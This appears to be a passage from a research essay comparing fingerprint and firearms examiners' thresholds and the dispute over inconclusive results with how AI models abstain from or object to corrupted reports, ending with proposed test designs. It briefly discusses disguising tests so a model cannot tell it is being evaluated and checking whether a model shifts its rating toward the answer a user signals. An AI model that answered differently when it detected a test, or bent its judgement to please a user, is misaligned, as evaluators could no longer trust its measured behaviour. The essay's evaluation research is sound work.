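Personality and working conditions may explain some of the differences between examiners. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) had 56 American examiners compare 14 pairs of prints that had divided examiners in earlier research. The examiners then saw two more latent prints, each of which started as a small fragment and grew over 13 steps, and made a new decision at every step. The researchers measured each examiner's threshold by the number of identifications they made out of a possible 40.

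The evidence that personality affects identifications is weak. Examiners with a stronger need for closure, a desire for certainty and firm answers, made more identifications (r = 0.31), as did those who reported more stress (r = 0.27). These correlations account for about 10 and 7 percent of the variance. The 95 percent interval for the need for closure correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.53, and neither correlation would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three traits tested.

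All the prints came from matching pairs, so every identification was correct. Examiners who made more identifications may have been less cautious or more skilled, and Aggadi and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A test that contains only corrupted reports has the same flaw, because a model that objects more often may be better at detecting corruption or just more inclined to object.

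Examiners' thresholds varied widely on the piece-by-piece prints. On one print, six examiners never made an identification, while another made one at all 13 steps. Examiners were moderately consistent across material, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.45 between the three parts of the test. The correlation between AI models' rejection rates on impossible beams and impossible disks was similar, at 0.53, but it is based on only 12 models.

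### Are inconclusive results errors?

Reported error rates for examiners are often very low, but they depend on how researchers count inconclusive results. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated them for the fingerprint data and for a study of bullets:

| Pairs | Inconclusives left out | Counted as correct | Counted as errors |
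|---|---|---|---|
| Prints, different fingers | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Prints, same finger | 14.2% | 7.5% | 55% |
| Bullets, different guns | 1.8% | 0.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, same gun | 4.6% | 3.6% | 25% |

A fourth rule gives half credit for an inconclusive result, so its error rate falls midway between the last two columns. The rows for bullets cover only examiners who ruled out at least one gun from its individual marks. Some laboratories may forbid this, as the FBI does unless the examiner has a gun of the same make and model. Examiners who never did it either called bullets from different guns inconclusive or falsely identified them as coming from the same gun, so their error rate on those bullets was 100 percent if inconclusives are left out and 0.4 percent if they count as correct.

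Arkes and Koehler use signal detection theory to argue that error rates can leave out inconclusive results. In that theory, an examiner with three possible answers has two criteria, and an inconclusive result means that the evidence fell between them. An examiner who reports one makes no claim about the source that could be false. Calling the result an error requires knowing which answer the examiner should have given. Arkes and Koehler consider that question essentially unresolvable, according to Biedermann (2026) in *‘Inconclusives’*.

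Dror and Scurich argue that an inconclusive result can be an error, and propose judging it against the majority view of other examiners. This would identify examiners who avoid mistakes by rarely reaching a conclusion. Luby and Kadane describe two examiners who never reach a false conclusion, though one finds 95 percent of pairs inconclusive and the other 10 percent. An error rate that leaves out inconclusives would be zero for both.

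Biedermann replies that Dror and Scurich treat "inconclusive" as a third state of the world. Two prints come either from the same finger or from different ones, however difficult they are to compare, and "inconclusive" is only something an examiner says about them.

Luby and Kadane take a middle position. Suppose that eight examiners judge four pairs and a quarter of the results are inconclusive. If two examiners are inconclusive about everything and the others about nothing, the cause lies with the examiners. If all eight are inconclusive about the same pair and nothing else, the cause lies with the pair. For real data, they calculate

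r = variance between examiners ÷ (variance between examiners + variance between pairs)

and treat that share of the inconclusive results as failures. For fingerprints, r is 6.5 percent for the same finger and 15.5 percent for different fingers. For the examiners in the bullet rows above, it is 53 percent for the same gun and 74 percent for different guns. Counting 74 percent of the inconclusive results on different guns as failures would turn an error rate of 0.8 percent into a failure rate of roughly 43 percent.

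But agreement among examiners does not show that their caution was justified. If every examiner is too cautious about a pair, this method attributes their caution to the pair. The value of r also depends on how varied the pairs are, just as the share of variance due to AI models depends on the documents. Norms also affect inconclusive rates. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, a review of studies of firearms examiners, found stark differences in these rates between regions with different training and reporting norms.

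Leaving out inconclusive results also discards information. In Luby and Kadane's counts, which include prints that examiners called worthless, examiners reached no conclusion on 63 percent of same-finger pairs and 29 percent of different-finger pairs. For bullets, the rates were 22 percent when they came from the same gun and 66 percent when they came from different guns. Failing to reach a conclusion was therefore evidence for a match in the fingerprint study and against one in the bullet study.

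Morrison (2022), in *A plague on both your houses*, rejects both sides. He and Biedermann agree that examiners should stop reporting categories and instead state how strongly the features they observed support one source over another, which would leave no inconclusive results to dispute.

The dispute is easier to settle for AI models, because a researcher who knows how much the evidence was corrupted and states the penalties can work out whether abstaining was the better choice. Stating the penalties also makes the value judgement that Biedermann sees behind the word "error" an explicit part of the test.

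### Forcing a choice

Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, proposes removing the inconclusive option. He argues that a low error rate means little if examiners can skip the hard cases. In Thompson's model, examiners err on 0.2 percent of the different-finger pairs and 9.5 percent of the same-finger pairs on which they reach a conclusion. If they had to decide every case, using a single criterion halfway between their usual two criteria, the rates would be 1.8 and 17.7 percent.

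Under Albright's proposal, examiners always choose between identification and exclusion, and state their confidence on an eight-point scale. The scale provides seven cut-offs, so researchers can measure an examiner's sensitivity without depending on a single criterion. Tests with known answers would show how often the examiner is right at each level of confidence, so a jury could translate the examiner's stated confidence into a probability of being right.

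One objection is that a test is unrealistic if examiners can't decline to give a conclusion, as they can in real cases because mistakes are so harmful. Albright answers that juries need to know how likely a conclusion is to be right and should decide how much certainty is enough. A harder problem is that the link between confidence and accuracy may not carry over from fresh cartridge cases to corroded ones. It would hold only if examiners lowered their confidence appropriately as the task became harder. Studies of eyewitnesses suggest that people can do this, but Albright leaves it as a hypothesis for forensic examiners.

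Robson and colleagues used a forced choice with 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices, who rated difficult pairs on a 12-point scale from "sure different" to "sure same". The values of d′ and c are calculated from their counts:

| Group | True identifications | False identifications | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76.9% | 11.8% | 1.92 | +0.22 |
| Novices | 70.3% | 52.1% | 0.48 | −0.29 |

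The experts were much better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones and also more cautious about declaring a match. Comparing only true identifications would have hidden most of their advantage. Time limits and missing tools make these error rates a poor guide to casework.

Robson and colleagues recommend recording inconclusive results separately from forced choices, which preserves both kinds of information. Researchers testing an AI model can similarly record whether it objects during an ordinary task, then ask it in a separate conversation whether the report is corrupted and how confident it is in its answer.

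### What carries over to AI models

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) calls for validating forensic methods on samples whose source is certain. Using known ground truth in this way applies directly to testing AI models. The paper also describes how a crime laboratory in Houston slips fake cases into its examiners' normal work, because people may decide differently when they know they are being tested. A test of whether a model doubts its evidence should likewise look like an ordinary request for a profit margin, with no sign that it is about errors.

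The separate judgement of quality is also worth copying. Examiners assess the latent print before they see the exemplar, and Ulery and colleagues recorded any later change of mind. A researcher could ask a model to rate a report, then show it a question that indicates what answer the user wants and see whether the rating changes.

Blinding needs more care. Thompson calls information irrelevant to the examiner's task if it does not change how probable the observed features are under either hypothesis. A confession is irrelevant in this sense because it does not change how similar two prints from the same finger look. An examiner who uses the confession may be right more often, but a jury that also hears about it will count it twice. News that a company is under investigation would have the same effect on a model reading its annual report. If the model alone decides whether to trust the report,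 it should include the news in its base rate. If it advises someone who already knows about the investigation, it should base its objection on the figures.

Human examiners differ from AI models in their training, their accountability and the consequences of their errors. Examiners learn from samples with known answers and from colleagues who check their work. Their mistakes can damage their careers and send innocent people to prison. A language model in a test faces no such consequences, and several models hardly changed their behaviour when a prompt stated a penalty. Examiners are also separate people, so calling one model a thousand times is not equivalent to testing a thousand examiners. A human threshold is therefore a useful reference point for AI models, but not necessarily one they should match.

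None of these forensic studies gave examiners and AI models the same graded corruption. The test that showed prints piece by piece comes closest to a graded dose for examiners, but it varied how much of a genuine print was visible rather than how much of it was corrupted. Al Nazi and colleagues had people and models judge the same mismatched videos, sounds and texts at four doses, but those people were annotators setting a target for abstention, not professionals deciding whether to trust a source.

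A direct comparison could give auditors and models the same annual reports, in versions with between 0 and 40 altered figures. Each auditor should see only one version of a given report, because they would remember it when reading another. A model could see every version, each in a new conversation. Both groups would need the same instructions, the same time to check the sums and the same stated penalties. Otherwise, a difference in thresholds might only reflect different working conditions.
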